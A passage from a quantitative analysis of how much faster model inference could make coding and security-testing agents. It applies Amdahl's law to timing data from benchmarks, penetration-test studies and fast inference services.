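This calculation exaggerates the effect somewhat, because it removes long calls from daily use but not from the benchmarks, which have some too. Long calls are probably more common in daily use, though, because people take a long time to answer questions and researchers ask agents to run experiments that could last for hours. A benchmark task usually has to finish unattended and within a time limit. In Wiedmann and colleagues' experiments, for example, no command could usefully run for longer than the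 5, 10 or 20 minutes allowed for the whole task.

None of the six studies ran the same model and harness on both daily work and a benchmark, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the setting from the effects of the models, the developers and the kind of work. The long calls explain arithmetically why g is low in the daily logs, but it is unclear whether other developers would have as many of them.

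### Compiled languages and large repositories

Builds should take the most time in large projects written in compiled languages such as C++ and Rust, but these studies offer little direct evidence about such projects. Choi and colleagues' BigCodeBench and APPS tasks use Python, which normally needs no separate build. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, tests, package installation and short Python programs took more than 80% of command time with either model, so any compiling outside those categories took less than 20%.

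Yuan and colleagues saw agents use compilers such as gcc and build tools such as make, but their breakdown counts commands instead of timing them and groups these programs with many other uncommon ones. Zhu and colleagues' logs could well include large builds, since the developers were working on computer systems. But the public version leaves out each command's full text, and the timings for individual programs cover only half of all shell calls.

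A simple calculation shows how much builds could matter. Suppose an agent spends 240 seconds generating and 60 seconds on tools, which gives g = 80%, about the same as Haiku after start-up. The durations of the builds below are invented, and the agent waits for each build to finish:

| Builds during the task | Total time (seconds) | g | Speedup ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 80% | 5 |
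| Three of 2 minutes | 660 | 36% | 1.6 |
| Three of 10 minutes | 2,100 | 11% | 1.1 |

Model generation takes four minutes in every row, so an infinitely fast model would save four minutes, which is most of the wait in the first row and hardly noticeable in the last. The share of time spent on generation in a Python benchmark could therefore greatly overstate how much faster inference would help on a project with slow builds.

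## Measured time on cyber tasks

A security agent looking for flaws in a program waits for builds, test programs and fuzzers, which run the program on many automatically varied inputs. An agent trying to break into a network waits for scans and for replies from remote machines. The measured share of time spent on generation varies even more than it does for software tasks. Generation took 4.5% of a typical run with one model in a set of break-in tests, and about 92% of one run in which an agent analyzed compiled programs. Faster inference could therefore speed up the first by at most 1.05 times and the second by at most about 12 times.

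### 400 break-in attempts on one server

The largest set of timings comes from *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026). Erdem ran 400 penetration tests, which are authorized attempts to break into a system, 100 with each of four models. The target was a server with three deliberate weaknesses: a practice web shop with a database flaw, a remote login with a weak password, and a file service open to anyone. Each run could last up to 25 turns, with at most one command per turn.

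| Model | Mean turns per run | Mean run length (seconds) | Median g | Speedup ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16.2 | About 430 | 4.5% | 1.05 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.0 | About 730 | 11.3% | 1.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11.4 | About 240 | 18.1% | 1.22 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, run locally | 11.8 | About 190 | 31.1% | 1.45 |

The run lengths are estimates, calculated by dividing the duration of each batch of 100 runs by 100 and subtracting the pause between runs. All four shares are below the 40–45% that Zheng and colleagues measured on software tasks.

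Multiplying run length by g gives roughly 20 seconds of generation per run for Gemini and 43 seconds for Claude. For Claude, that is just under 4 seconds per turn, within the 2.2–5.0 seconds Erdem reports for its successful replies.

Most of the waiting came from commands to copy out the web shop's entire database. Models often ran these commands, and the harness stopped each one after 300 seconds, about 70% of the length of Gemini's average run. Erdem names this timeout as the largest single contributor to the time outside inference.

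Qwen's share is higher partly because it failed more often. In 52 runs it reported that it had finished before breaking into all three services, and in another 20 it quit within three turns. Many of these runs would have ended before the slow database command. A model that stops before the slow part of a task can therefore have a higher g than one that completes the task.

Claude's median is also hard to interpret, because Anthropic's servers were overloaded during the tests and the resulting errors cut short 39 of its 100 runs. Most of those runs ended after about three turns, but the database command usually came around the fifth.

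### How much depends on the harness and the models

The 300-second limit was a setting in Erdem's harness, which also made the model wait for each command to finish. Suppose that Gemini's average run contained one full timeout, which would account for most of its 430 seconds. A 60-second limit would have shortened the run to 190 seconds and raised g from 4.5% to about 10%. If no command had timed out, g would still have been low, at about 15%.

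The shares were also low because the models replied quickly. Gemini generated for only about 1.2 seconds per turn. If it had reasoned for 20 seconds before each command and then issued the same commands, g would have been about 44%, even with the timeout. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4o-mini are small, cheap models, and Claude Sonnet 4 was about ten months old when Erdem ran the tests in March 2026. The harness also kept only about the last five exchanges of each cloud model's conversation, which limited prefill time. The results are therefore weak evidence about current models that reason at length over a long history.

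Some features of the tests instead raised g. The database tool kept its findings from earlier runs, and Erdem estimates that this saved 5–30 seconds of waiting in 398 of the 400 runs, compared with a first visit to the server. In 49 runs, GPT-4o-mini also continued to the turn limit after breaking into all three services, so part of its measured time came after it had finished the task.

Generation takes up a larger share of the time at the start of a run than over the whole run. All four models typically first broke in between the fourth and sixth turns, after roughly 15–30 seconds. Four Claude replies take about 9–20 seconds, so generation must have filled much of that interval. Faster inference could therefore speed up the first break-in by considerably more than the 1.22× ceiling for a whole run.

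The agent would probably need more than 15–30 seconds on a server it had never seen. For Claude and Gemini, the first success was usually detecting the database flaw, a step that the stored findings had sped up.

### Slow planning with a reasoning model

An earlier experiment shows how much slow reasoning can change the share of an agent's time spent on model generation. In *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, Happe and Cito (2025) gave an agent access to a simulated company network running Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, made the plans, and the faster GPT-4o chose the commands and read their output.

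The agent prompted o1 twice in each planning round, once to update the plan (56 seconds on average) and once to select the next task (33 seconds). It completed 274 rounds over six two-hour runs, so o1 spent about 6.8 of the 12 hours generating. Therefore, g is at least 57%, and the speedup ceiling is at least 2.3.

The true share must be higher, because the other 43% includes GPT-4o's replies as well as the commands. GPT-4o averaged nearly five turns per planning round. Assuming each reply took 3 seconds, g would be about 66%.

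The speed of the planning model, o1, could explain most of the difference from Erdem's results. A round took 158 seconds on average, including 69 seconds on steps that didn't use o1. If a model had answered both planning prompts in 4 seconds each, about Claude Sonnet 4's pace in Erdem's tests, planning would have taken only 10% of the round. But a faster model might not have planned well enough. When Happe and Cito used GPT-4o to update the plan, the agent could no longer complete attacks with several dependent steps.

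Happe and Cito also removed some potential waits. In early tests the agent installed a vulnerability scanner whose database update can take up to six hours, so they told it not to use that scanner. One such update could have filled an entire two-hour run and reduced g to nearly zero.

Their harness stopped any command after 10 minutes. Some commands reached that limit only because they were waiting for typed input that the agent could not supply. Others listened to network traffic and had no natural end, so they ran until the harness stopped them. As in Erdem's tests, some of the tool time reflects the harness's time limit more than the work the tools had to do.

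### Attack phases, model calls and tokens

Security researchers often report time by stage of the attack, which doesn't show how much of it was model generation. *Automation-Exploit* (Andreucci and Castiglione, 2026) tested cooperating agents on eight targets. Reconnaissance, which included gathering information and copying files from the target, took 793 minutes, or 77.2% of the time. Exploitation took 19.9%. Building replicas of target programs, so that the agents could test risky steps without crashing the real ones, took 2.9%.

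Reconnaissance and exploitation both contain model calls and tool calls, so the percentage of time spent in each phase doesn't determine g, generation's share of total time. Suppose that generation takes 70% of exploitation and none of the replica building. If it also takes 20% of reconnaissance, g is 29% and the speedup ceiling is 1.4. If it takes 80% of reconnaissance, g is 76% and the ceiling is 4.1.

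In one passage, Andreucci and Castiglione attribute the long runs to inference, context handling and building replicas. In another, they attribute them to reconnaissance, because it reads from the target's network ports one after another. Only timestamps for the model requests could show how much of the time each cause accounts for.

A system that makes more model calls doesn't necessarily take longer. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) compares several penetration-testing systems, and the fastest, CTFSolver, made a large number of model calls. The slowest spent much of its time on overhead in the software framework that coordinated its agents. Another system, VulnBot, made far fewer calls than one of the others but still took longer. It opened a new remote connection for every command, and a stalled command could hold it up for 120 seconds.

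Token counts have a similar limitation. *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (2026) reports how long agents took to find flaws in C and C++ projects, but it measures each activity in tokens rather than time. An agent that waits ten minutes for a fuzzer uses hardly any tokens in that time.

### Finding flaws in programs

The best timing data from 2026 frontier models comes from *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), which gave three agents 100 tasks each. For each task, an agent received compiled copies of a program from before and after a security fix, without the source code. It had to find the flaw in the older version and, if possible, exploit it.

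| Agent and model | Mean time (hours) | Mean model calls | Mean tool calls | Seconds per model call, tools included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 1.26 | 116 | 131 | 39 |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 | 2.13 | 286 | 283 | 27 |
| Kimi Code, Kimi K3 | 5.80 | 487 | 503 | 43 |

The last column is total time divided by model calls, so it combines generation with tool time. The mix can differ greatly between runs. In a Claude run of 2.11 hours, model requests took about 116 minutes, which gives a g of 92%. In a Codex run of 30.2 minutes, a single command that analyzed both versions of the program took 7.9 minutes, so g was at most 74% and faster inference could give a speedup of at most 3.8x. These are selected runs and don't show the average g.

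Codex also used a fuzzer on 34 of the 100 tasks. A fuzzer can run for as long as the agent lets it, but the agent doesn't have to wait if the fuzzer runs in the background while the model studies the code.

Generation also seems to have taken most of the time in tests of smaller models. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen models on a single GPU. Given a program's source code and a description of a known flaw, the agents had to produce an input that made the program crash. On the four hardest tasks, the median run with Qwen3.5 27B took 2,777 seconds. With the same model's weights stored at lower precision, which makes it run faster, the median fell to 1,508 seconds, while the number of tool calls barely changed, from 72 to 76.

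That comparison implies that g was at least 46%, because faster generation can't save more time than generation originally took. A comparison with another model gives a higher estimate. A low-precision version of Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, which generates faster, made 117 tool calls in a median run of 352 seconds, so its calls averaged at most about 3 seconds each. If the 27B model's 72 calls were equally quick, they took at most about 217 of its 2,777 seconds, and g was at least 92%. This estimate is rough because it combines medians and assumes that the two models ran similar commands.

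The timings leave out build time, one of the main waits in this kind of work. The agents had no compiler and instead sent each candidate input to a server that held finished builds. Including build time would have lowered g.

Some runs got stuck on a command. The harness terminated 17 of the 360 runs, 11 of them while waiting for the same test program to return. The full-precision version of Qwen3.8 27B often set its own time limit when it ran this program, so it could continue after a hang. The low-precision version never set one, and two of its three runs on that task ended after about 12 minutes with the agent still waiting.

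Repairing a flaw also involves builds and tests, but the timings can be misleading. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) reports that Claude Code's shell commands could add tens of minutes to a run, though the same commands finished in under a second outside the harness. The model server's logs showed that the harness was making a separate stream of model requests in connection with the commands. Changing a setting removed almost all of the extra time, and the length of a run then matched the project's build and test times. Timing the commands from call to result would have counted those model requests as tool time.

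Longer reasoning does not necessarily make the whole task slower. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) tested a model on 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel at two settings, Medium and XHigh, names that normally refer to how much a model reasons. Runs averaged 33.8 minutes at Medium and 19.3 at XHigh, which also reproduced more of the flaws (56% against 47%). Some failed runs at Medium lasted nearly five hours. These are total times, so they don't show how much of the difference came from generation.

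### Contests and live networks

In a security contest, the agent attacks a small program or machine that the organizers built. The target often runs on the same computer as the agent or close to it, and there is usually no large project to build. Generation should therefore take most of the time, except in challenges that need a long computation, such as guessing a password by trying millions of candidates.

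There is little evidence to test this expectation. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* gives average times for solved challenges. *MobileCybench* (2026), which tests agents on mobile apps, records the time, turns and tool calls of runs with a two-hour budget. Some of its recorded times include container set-up and shutdown, which is why the longest, 134.6 minutes, exceeds the budget. Neither paper separates generation time from tool time.

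The gap is more serious for live networks, where the waits are likely to be longest. Erdem used models that are now well behind the frontier, as did Happe and Cito, and Andreucci and Castiglione broke down time only by phase. None of these studies reports the share of time that a 2026 frontier model spends on generation while breaking into a network.

A calculation in *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (dos Santos, 2026) suggests how much time faster models could save on one small part of the work, deciding what to do after each test request to a website. Claude Opus 4.8 took 1.5–3.0 seconds per reply in the paper's set-up. At 2 seconds each, 50 decisions would take 100 seconds. A small specialized classifier that needs 33 milliseconds per decision would take 1.65 seconds.

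dos Santos concludes that the network would then take most of the time. If each request takes 0.2 seconds, an invented figure, the network adds 10 seconds in both cases. Replacing the model would reduce g from 91% to 14% and make the sequence 9.4 times as fast. A website that limited how often the agent could send requests would reduce the gain.

Test networks also shorten the time an agent waits for people to act. Some attacks on a company network work only when an employee logs in or opens a shared folder. In Happe and Cito's network, simulated users did this at least every five minutes, so the agent could catch them within its 10-minute command limit. In a real company at night, the agent might wait hours for the same event.

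## Calculating the largest possible speedup and checking it against faster systems

In measurements on software and cyber tasks, model generation takes from 4.5% to 98% of an agent's time. By Amdahl's law, the largest possible speedup from faster generation therefore ranges from 1.05 to 50 times. The last column of the table shows the overall speedup if generation became 15 times faster, about the increase OpenAI's fastest services offered in 2026.

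| Source | Work | g | Ceiling | Speedup with 15× faster generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdem | Break-in tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4.5% | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| *TomasuLLM* | Its most tool-heavy task | 26% | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Choi and colleagues | Answering questions from local documents | 38% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Daily coding | 41% | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Choi and colleagues | Coding benchmarks | 61% | 2.6 | 2.3 |
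| *TomasuLLM* | SWE-bench Verified | 65% | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Lowest of 20 combinations | 71% | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Highest of 20 combinations | 98% | 50 | 11.7 |

Some of these generation shares come from subtracting tool time from the total. When Choi and colleagues timed agents that answer questions by searching a local document collection, the search took 62% of the time, leaving at most 38% for generation. On two benchmarks that need web searches, web services took 49% of the time and local summarizing of the results took 10.5%, so g was about 40%. In the baseline runs for *TomasuLLM*, tools took 35% of the time on SWE-bench Verified (a checked subset of SWE-bench), 40% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and 74% on the Parameter golf task. The remaining time can include harness overhead, so g could be lower than the table shows.

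The higher a task's ceiling, the faster generation must become to approach it. A task gets halfway to its ceiling when generation becomes k = g/(1−g) times faster, because the remaining generation then takes as long as the environment. At g = 80%, generation has to become 4 times faster to reach a 2.5× speedup, half the ceiling of 5×. At g = 98%, it has to become 49 times faster to reach 25×, half the ceiling of 50×. That ceiling is also imprecise, since a share that rounds to 98% could mean a ceiling from 40× to 67×.

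### Averaging over tasks

Suppose that task A has 100 seconds of generation and 1 second of tool time, while task B has 100 seconds of generation and 900 seconds of tool time. Together they take 1,101 seconds, and 901 of those would remain with an infinitely fast model, so the speedup ceiling for both together is 1.22. Averaging their generation shares, 99% and 10%, gives 54.5%, which wrongly implies a ceiling of 2.2. Averaging the two tasks' ceilings, 101 and 1.11, gives 51, which is even further off.

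The mean share is wrong here because it gives both tasks equal weight, although B takes ten times as long. The correct share is total generation time divided by total wall-clock time, 200/1,101 or 18%. This assumes the tasks run one after the other. If they run in parallel, the pair finishes when B does, so faster inference can at best cut the time from 1,000 seconds to 900, a speedup of 1.11.

The choice of average makes a large difference in the TraceLab logs. Treating the medians, 28.8 seconds of generation and 0.3 seconds of tool time, as one request gives g = 99% and a ceiling of 97. The total hours give g = 41% and a ceiling of 1.7. (The medians don't describe a real request either. The median response time was 38.3 seconds, longer than the two combined.)

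Generation still takes longer than tool use at the 90th percentile (3.7 minutes against 2.3), but at the 99th percentile tool use takes longer (34.4 minutes against 13.6). An extremely fast model would therefore make a large share of requests feel almost immediate, but it would cut the developers' total wait only from 2,783 hours to about 1,650. Typical requests are the best guide to whether the agent feels responsive, while estimating how much sooner a long project could finish requires the totals, and preferably the critical path through the project.

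Benchmark averages can have the same problem. If all non-tool time after start-up was spent on generation, Zheng and colleagues' mean tool share for Claude Haiku 4.5 implies a maximum speedup of 5.1 times, while their median implies 8.6 times. For GLM, the mean and median were almost equal, so the choice hardly matters. Neither the mean nor the median gives the maximum speedup for the whole set of tasks, which depends on how long each task took.

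### Measuring on a fast or slow system

A ceiling is relative to the system on which someone measured g. If generation becomes k times faster and the environment doesn't change, the new generation share is

g_new = (g/k) / ((1−g) + g/k)

The numerator is the generation time that remains, and the denominator is the new total. For example, g was at least 82% on SWE-bench Pro in Yuan and colleagues' tests, where the model produced about 30 tokens per second. At 750 tokens per second, k would be 25, so a task with g = 82% would finish 4.7 times as fast and its generation share would fall to 15%.

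Further improvements in inference speed could make the fast system at most 1.18 times faster, but it is already 4.7 times as fast as the slower system. Multiplying the two figures gives the original ceiling of about 5.6. Someone who measured only the fast system would miss the 4.7-fold gain and might conclude that inference speed hardly matters, because generation now takes a small share of the agent's time.

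An overloaded server, by contrast, makes the possible gain look larger. When Yuan and colleagues increased the number of Terminal-Bench agents sharing their server from 15 to 25, the agents' conversations no longer fit together in GPU memory, and the share of input supplied by the cache fell from 99% to 19%. Each request's output slowed from 30 to 10 tokens per second. Based on their prefill figures, the average request time rose from about 12 seconds to about 44.

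If tools took as long as before, that slowdown would raise g from 82% to about 95% and the ceiling from 5.6 to 18. The ceiling would rise only because the run took longer to begin with, and the best achievable finishing time would stay the same. A vendor that compares a fast chip with a congested server can therefore report a much larger speedup than a customer with a well-run server would get.

Generation can also slow down during a run as the prompt gets longer. In the Codex logs that Zhu and colleagues collected, typical output speed, including the wait for the first token, fell from about 43 tokens per second with prompts of 12,000–23,000 tokens to 29 with prompts near 185,000. Measuring g on short conversations could therefore underestimate it for long ones, if the tools take equally long in both.

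### Faster decode and the wait for the first token

Many fast services and chips mainly improve decode. Let d be the share of generation time that goes to decode. If decode alone becomes k times faster, the speedup is

S = 1 / ((1−g) + g(1−d) + gd/k)

and the ceiling is 1/(1−gd) instead of 1/(1−g).

The lowest decode share (d) in Yuan and colleagues' tests with a working prompt cache was 91%. With that value and g = 82%, speeding up decode alone can make the agent at most 3.9 times faster, compared with 5.6 times for speeding up all of generation. The gap is much larger when g is very high. On DABstep, the data-analysis benchmark with the highest values of g, prefill took about 5% of request time with five agents on the server. If g is 98% and prefill doesn't get faster, the limit falls from 50 times to about 14.

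Prefill's share of the time stayed below 10% even when the cache stopped working. When the number of Terminal-Bench agents on the server rose from 15 to 25, prefill time rose from 0.51 to 3.46 seconds per request. Its share rose only from 4.4% to 7.8%, because the extra prefill work competed with decode and slowed it down too. A faster cache or more memory could therefore speed up decode without changing the chip.

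Users of a remote service also wait for the network and for queues. The average Codex step in the TraceLab logs produced 415 tokens, which takes 6.8 seconds at the median decode speed of 61 tokens per second. The estimated wait of 3.1 seconds before the first token therefore makes up 31% of the step's generation time. The share is half for a median-length output, but it is lower for the average step because long outputs account for much of the total time. If the 31% applied to all the generation in the logs, faster decode could speed up the work by at most 1.4 times, not 1.7.

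Anthropic's fast mode offers up to 2.5 times as many output tokens per second from some Claude models, but Anthropic warns in its documentation that the benefit is mainly in output speed rather than time to first token. If 31% of generation time comes before the first token and doesn't change, making decode 2.5 times as fast makes generation as a whole only 1.7 times as fast. An agent with g = 80% would then finish the task 1.5 times as fast, compared with 1.9 times if all generation ran 2.5 times as fast.

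### Codex-Spark against the prediction

On February 12, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a coding model that runs on Cerebras hardware and generates more than 1,000 tokens per second. OpenAI's previous flagship models generated roughly 65 (Yu and Nathan, 2026, *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API*), so k is about 15. If nothing else changed, a task should finish 1.6 times as fast at g = 41% and 4.0 times as fast at g = 80%.

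The published task times are estimates. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) describes how the company calculated them:

duration = output tokens / decode speed + prefill tokens / prefill speed + tool time + network overhead

This includes the main parts of an agent's run but has no separate term for queues, harness overhead or start-up. Those delays would reduce the speedup a user sees.

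According to The Decoder's *OpenAI has yet another new coding model*, OpenAI's chart for SWE-Bench Pro shows Spark reaching similar accuracy in two to three minutes, compared with 15 to 17 minutes for GPT-5.3-Codex. The speedup is therefore somewhere between 5 and 8.5. Amdahl's law also works in reverse, giving the share that would explain an observed speedup:

g = (1 − 1/S) / (1 − 1/k)

With k = 15, a speedup of 5 to 8.5 implies that g was between 86% and 95%, which is consistent with Yuan and colleagues' minimum of 82% on the same benchmark. But this agreement is weak evidence for the formula, because OpenAI changed other things besides the speed.

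Spark is a smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex. By default, it makes minimal edits and doesn't run tests unless the user asks. Fewer edits could reduce the number of tokens, and skipping tests reduces tool time, so a task could speed up by more than the ceiling for faster inference alone. In the invented bug-fix example from the start, which has a ceiling of 2, generating 15 times faster and skipping the two test runs would cut the time from 240 seconds to about 66, a speedup of 3.6. However, the agent would have missed the failure that the first test run caught.

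The models also differ in accuracy. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Spark scored 58.4% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3%, The Decoder reports. A fairer comparison might let the larger model spend less time reasoning until its accuracy matches Spark's. A Hacker News user, nvanlandschoot, tried this with the points on OpenAI's SWE-Bench Pro chart and got a speedup of only about 1.37. The exact number deserves little weight because it comes from a brief forum comment based on reading a chart, but it does show that the speedup depends heavily on which reasoning settings one compares. The small speedup doesn't imply that g was low, because the larger model saved time by generating less.

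Informal tests found larger gains. Turing College asked both models to build a browser version of the game Snake. GPT-5.3-Codex took six minutes and Spark took 50 seconds, making Spark about seven times as fast. But Spark's version missed some collisions with the left wall and leaked memory when the game restarted. If the user needs a correct program, the comparison should include the time to fix those bugs. Another user in nvanlandschoot's thread saw a roughly fivefold improvement over Claude Code on well-specified parts of a large Rust project, but the two setups differed in model and harness as well as speed.

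### The overhead that faster inference exposed

OpenAI's service began to limit the speedup before Spark launched. Yu and Nathan divide the time in a Codex run into work in the API (the service that receives and processes requests), inference on GPUs, and work on the user's computer. When inference was slow, few people noticed the API's overhead, but with a model producing 1,000 tokens per second, users had to wait for OpenAI's ordinary processors before they could use the fast chips.

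A fixed API delay limits the speedup from faster decoding, just as compiler start-up does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a step produces 300 tokens and the API adds half a second. Raising decode speed from 65 to 1,000 tokens per second makes decoding about 15 times faster, but the whole request only 6.4 times faster. Also cutting the API delay to a tenth of a second would make the request about 13 times faster than it was originally.

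OpenAI started to reduce this overhead around November 2025. Its engineers kept processed tokens and model settings in memory, removed some internal network hops, and sped up the classifiers that flag unsafe conversations. Time to first token improved by nearly 45%, but Yu and Nathan write that the overhead was still too large for Spark.

The API still treated every request as independent. After each tool call, it validated and processed the conversation again, even when most of it had not changed. This work was separate from the model's prefill, which prompt caching had already shortened. It grew with the length of the conversation, so it slowed long agent runs the most.

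The engineers solved this by keeping one connection open for the whole run, using a protocol called WebSocket. In an early prototype, the service paused the model's response whenever the agent needed a tool and resumed it when the result arrived. That avoided nearly all the repeated work, but developers would have had to rewrite their software. The released version keeps the familiar request format and stores the previous response, tool definitions and processed tokens in memory while the connection is open, so some safety classifiers can check only the new input. The service can also finish tasks such as billing while the next request is running.

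The changes made agent loops 40% faster from end to end, according to Yu and Nathan. OpenAI's Spark announcement says the improvements included 80% less overhead per round trip between the user's computer and the server, 30% less overhead per token, and a 50% shorter time to first token. InfoQ's *OpenAI Introduces Websocket-Based Execution Mode to Reduce Latency in Agentic Workflows* reports similar gains for some companies that build coding tools: up to 40% for Vercel, 39% for Cline on multi-file work, and up to 30% for Cursor.

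From these numbers, the overhead appears to have been large. If "40% faster" means that a run took 40% less time, and removing 80% of the overhead produced all of that gain, the overhead must have taken half the original time. If it means that agents worked at 1.4 times their previous speed, the overhead took about 36%. Both estimates are rough because the 40% and the 80% may describe different workloads.

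Generation time measured from logs on a user's computer would normally include this overhead, so the maximum speedup of 1/(1−g) overstates what is possible with a faster chip alone. It still applies if the provider improves both the chip and the service around it, as OpenAI did here.

### The same model at different speeds

A faster service for an existing model gives a cleaner test than Spark. On August 13, 2026, OpenAI announced a limited preview of such a service for GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Previewing Ultrafast mode*, it promises up to 14 times the standard speed and up to 750 tokens per second. OpenAI has not published the standard speed, but Vaughan (2026), in *GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast Preview*, calculates about 54 tokens per second from those two figures. Cerebras, which supplies the hardware, says the weights, numerical precision and reasoning settings are the same as on OpenAI's standard service.

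If generation becomes 14 times faster (k = 14), the formula predicts a speedup of 1.6 when generation takes 41% of the agent's time (g = 41%) and 3.9 when it takes 80%. Cerebras measured a speedup of 5.6, with no loss of quality, on GDP-Val, a benchmark of professional work such as legal briefs and financial models. That implies a g of about 88%, or more if the average increase in generation speed was less than the advertised maximum. g must have been at least 82%, because below that even an infinitely fast model could not have produced a 5.6-fold speedup.

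A share of 88% is plausible for work that involves a lot of writing and few long builds, but it isn't evidence that software projects would speed up as much. The test also comes from the company that sells the chips.

Cerebras also compared Ultrafast with Claude Fable 5 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions. Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes, and Ultrafast was nearly 7 times as fast. Vaughan reports that Cerebras claims Ultrafast is 11 times as fast as Fable 5, so the speedup on the whole benchmark was smaller than the claimed one. But the two models ran in different harnesses and may have produced different numbers of tokens, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference came from tool time or overhead.

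Estimates of such gains can easily omit the time spent running tools. Vaughan describes a main agent that asks one sub-agent to verify a code change and another to write tests, then combines the results. Counting only generation, the three turns take 27 seconds on the standard service, at 9 seconds each, and just under 2 seconds in total on Ultrafast. If verifying the change also includes a hypothetical 30-second test run, the totals become 57 and 32 seconds, and the speedup drops from 14 times to 1.8 times.

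The best independent test covers a smaller increase in speed. In *Codex vs Claude*, the software company Lansweeper ran GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex on one small task, with OpenAI's Fast mode on and off. The agent had to find and correct errors in the written description of a notification sound without changing the working code. Lansweeper tested both modes through the API and through a subscription, with five runs in each of the four conditions.

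| Access | Standard (seconds) | Fast (seconds) | Time saved (seconds) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API | 49.7 | 25.5 | 24.2 | 1.95 |
| Subscription | 87.6 | 64.0 | 23.6 | 1.37 |

The subscription runs took about 38 seconds longer than the API runs with and without Fast mode, so Fast mode saved almost the same number of seconds on both. A simple explanation is that the model did about the same work in both cases, and the subscription added about 38 seconds that Fast mode didn't shorten.

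If Fast mode doubled generation speed (Vaughan's approximate figure for GPT-5.6 Sol), the model spent about 48 seconds generating without Fast mode. Generation would make up 97% of the standard API run and 55% of the subscription run. The largest possible speedup for the subscription run would be 2.2 times, even though both runs used the same agent, model and task. Lansweeper's results don't show why the subscription run took 38 seconds longer. Possible causes include queues, other service overhead and slower generation.

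Other explanations are possible because the actual increase in speed is uncertain. OpenAI's *Speed* lists Fast mode as 1.5 times faster for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 on a subscription. If that also applied to GPT-5.6 Sol, generation would account for 81% of the subscription run. Lansweeper could confirm that its software requested Fast mode, but not that OpenAI's servers applied it to every call. Five runs is also a small sample. An earlier batch of three Fast runs on the subscription included one that took 179 seconds, nearly three times the later average.

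Even so, the test shows that how a user accesses the model can matter as much as its advertised speed. Switching from the subscription to the API, without Fast mode, made the task 1.76 times as fast, while turning on Fast mode within the subscription made it only 1.37 times as fast. Average quality scores ranged from 9.0 to 9.6 out of 10 with no consistent pattern, so the speedups don't seem to have come from less careful work.

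### When a faster agent takes more steps

Amdahl's law assumes that the agent does the same work at any speed. The Qwen models in Wiedmann and colleagues' scientific tasks did not meet this assumption. The smallest model generated text 1.8 times as fast as the largest, which spent 45% of its time on generation. If each step involved the same work, the formula predicts that the smallest would complete 1.25 times as many steps per minute. It came close, completing 1.18 times as many (7.2 against 6.1).

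The smallest model generated faster but didn't finish its tasks sooner, which Wiedmann and colleagues explain by its taking "more and shorter steps". Its run times here are calculated from the paper's averages for the two larger models and for all three together. On the three tasks that required a specialist model, the smallest model averaged about 410 seconds and 41 steps per run, while the largest averaged 342 seconds and 25 steps. On the astronomy questions, the smallest averaged about 241 seconds and the largest 159.

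The extra steps didn't produce better answers on the astronomy questions either, where the smallest model got 62.6% right and the largest 71.5%. The smallest model probably needed more attempts to get its code working because it was less capable, so this comparison doesn't show that speeding up an unchanged model would make it take more steps. It does show why tokens per second can't predict which of two different models will finish first. Artificial Analysis' independent *Coding Agent Benchmarks* reports the running time of the whole task for this reason and notes that an agent with a fast model can still be slower overall.

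Agents can also take longer to finish a task when the environment gets faster. *cua-speedrun* (2026) timed agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. With GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort, the average task took 89.5 seconds, of which the environment took 12.68. A faster way of passing actions and screenshots between the model and the computer cut the environment's part to 0.34 seconds. The average task would have taken about 77 seconds if nothing else had changed, but it took 99 seconds.

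The agent could have paused for about 100 milliseconds after an action to let the application update, but current models don't use such short waits well. The time outside the environment rose from about 77 seconds to 99, more than cancelling the saving. A prediction based on the original time shares would have had the total time falling, when it actually rose.

The number of model calls can matter more than the speed of each one. When *cua-speedrun* limited GPT-6 Astra to one action per response at its highest reasoning setting, the average task took 183 seconds instead of 127, with the same score of 91.6%. Allowing several actions per response made the agent 1.44 times as fast at the same inference speed. Across the agents tested, the fast ones finished sooner because they generated fewer tokens, rather than because of faster generation.

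## How far tool, build and test time can be shortened

The speedup ceiling, 1/(1−g), applies only if environment time stays the same. Suppose generation takes 40% of an agent's time (g = 0.4), close to the 41% in Zhu and colleagues' logs of daily coding. An infinitely fast model would then make the task 1/0.6 = 1.67 times as fast. Halving environment time with the same model would make it 1/(0.4 + 0.3) = 1.43 times as fast. Matching that first speedup without a faster model would require cutting environment time by two-thirds, from 60% of the original total to 20%.

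If model generation takes a fraction g of an agent's time, cutting tool, build and test time by a fraction g/(1−g) would save as much time as an infinitely fast model. That is a 43% cut at g = 0.3 and a 100% cut at g = 0.5. When g is above 0.5, an infinitely fast model would save more time than eliminating tool, build and test time entirely.

The two kinds of improvement also help each other. This table gives the speedup at g = 0.4:

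| Cut in environment time | Same model | 10× faster generation | Infinitely fast generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| Half | 1.43 | 2.94 | 3.33 |
| Two-thirds | 1.67 | 4.17 | 5 |

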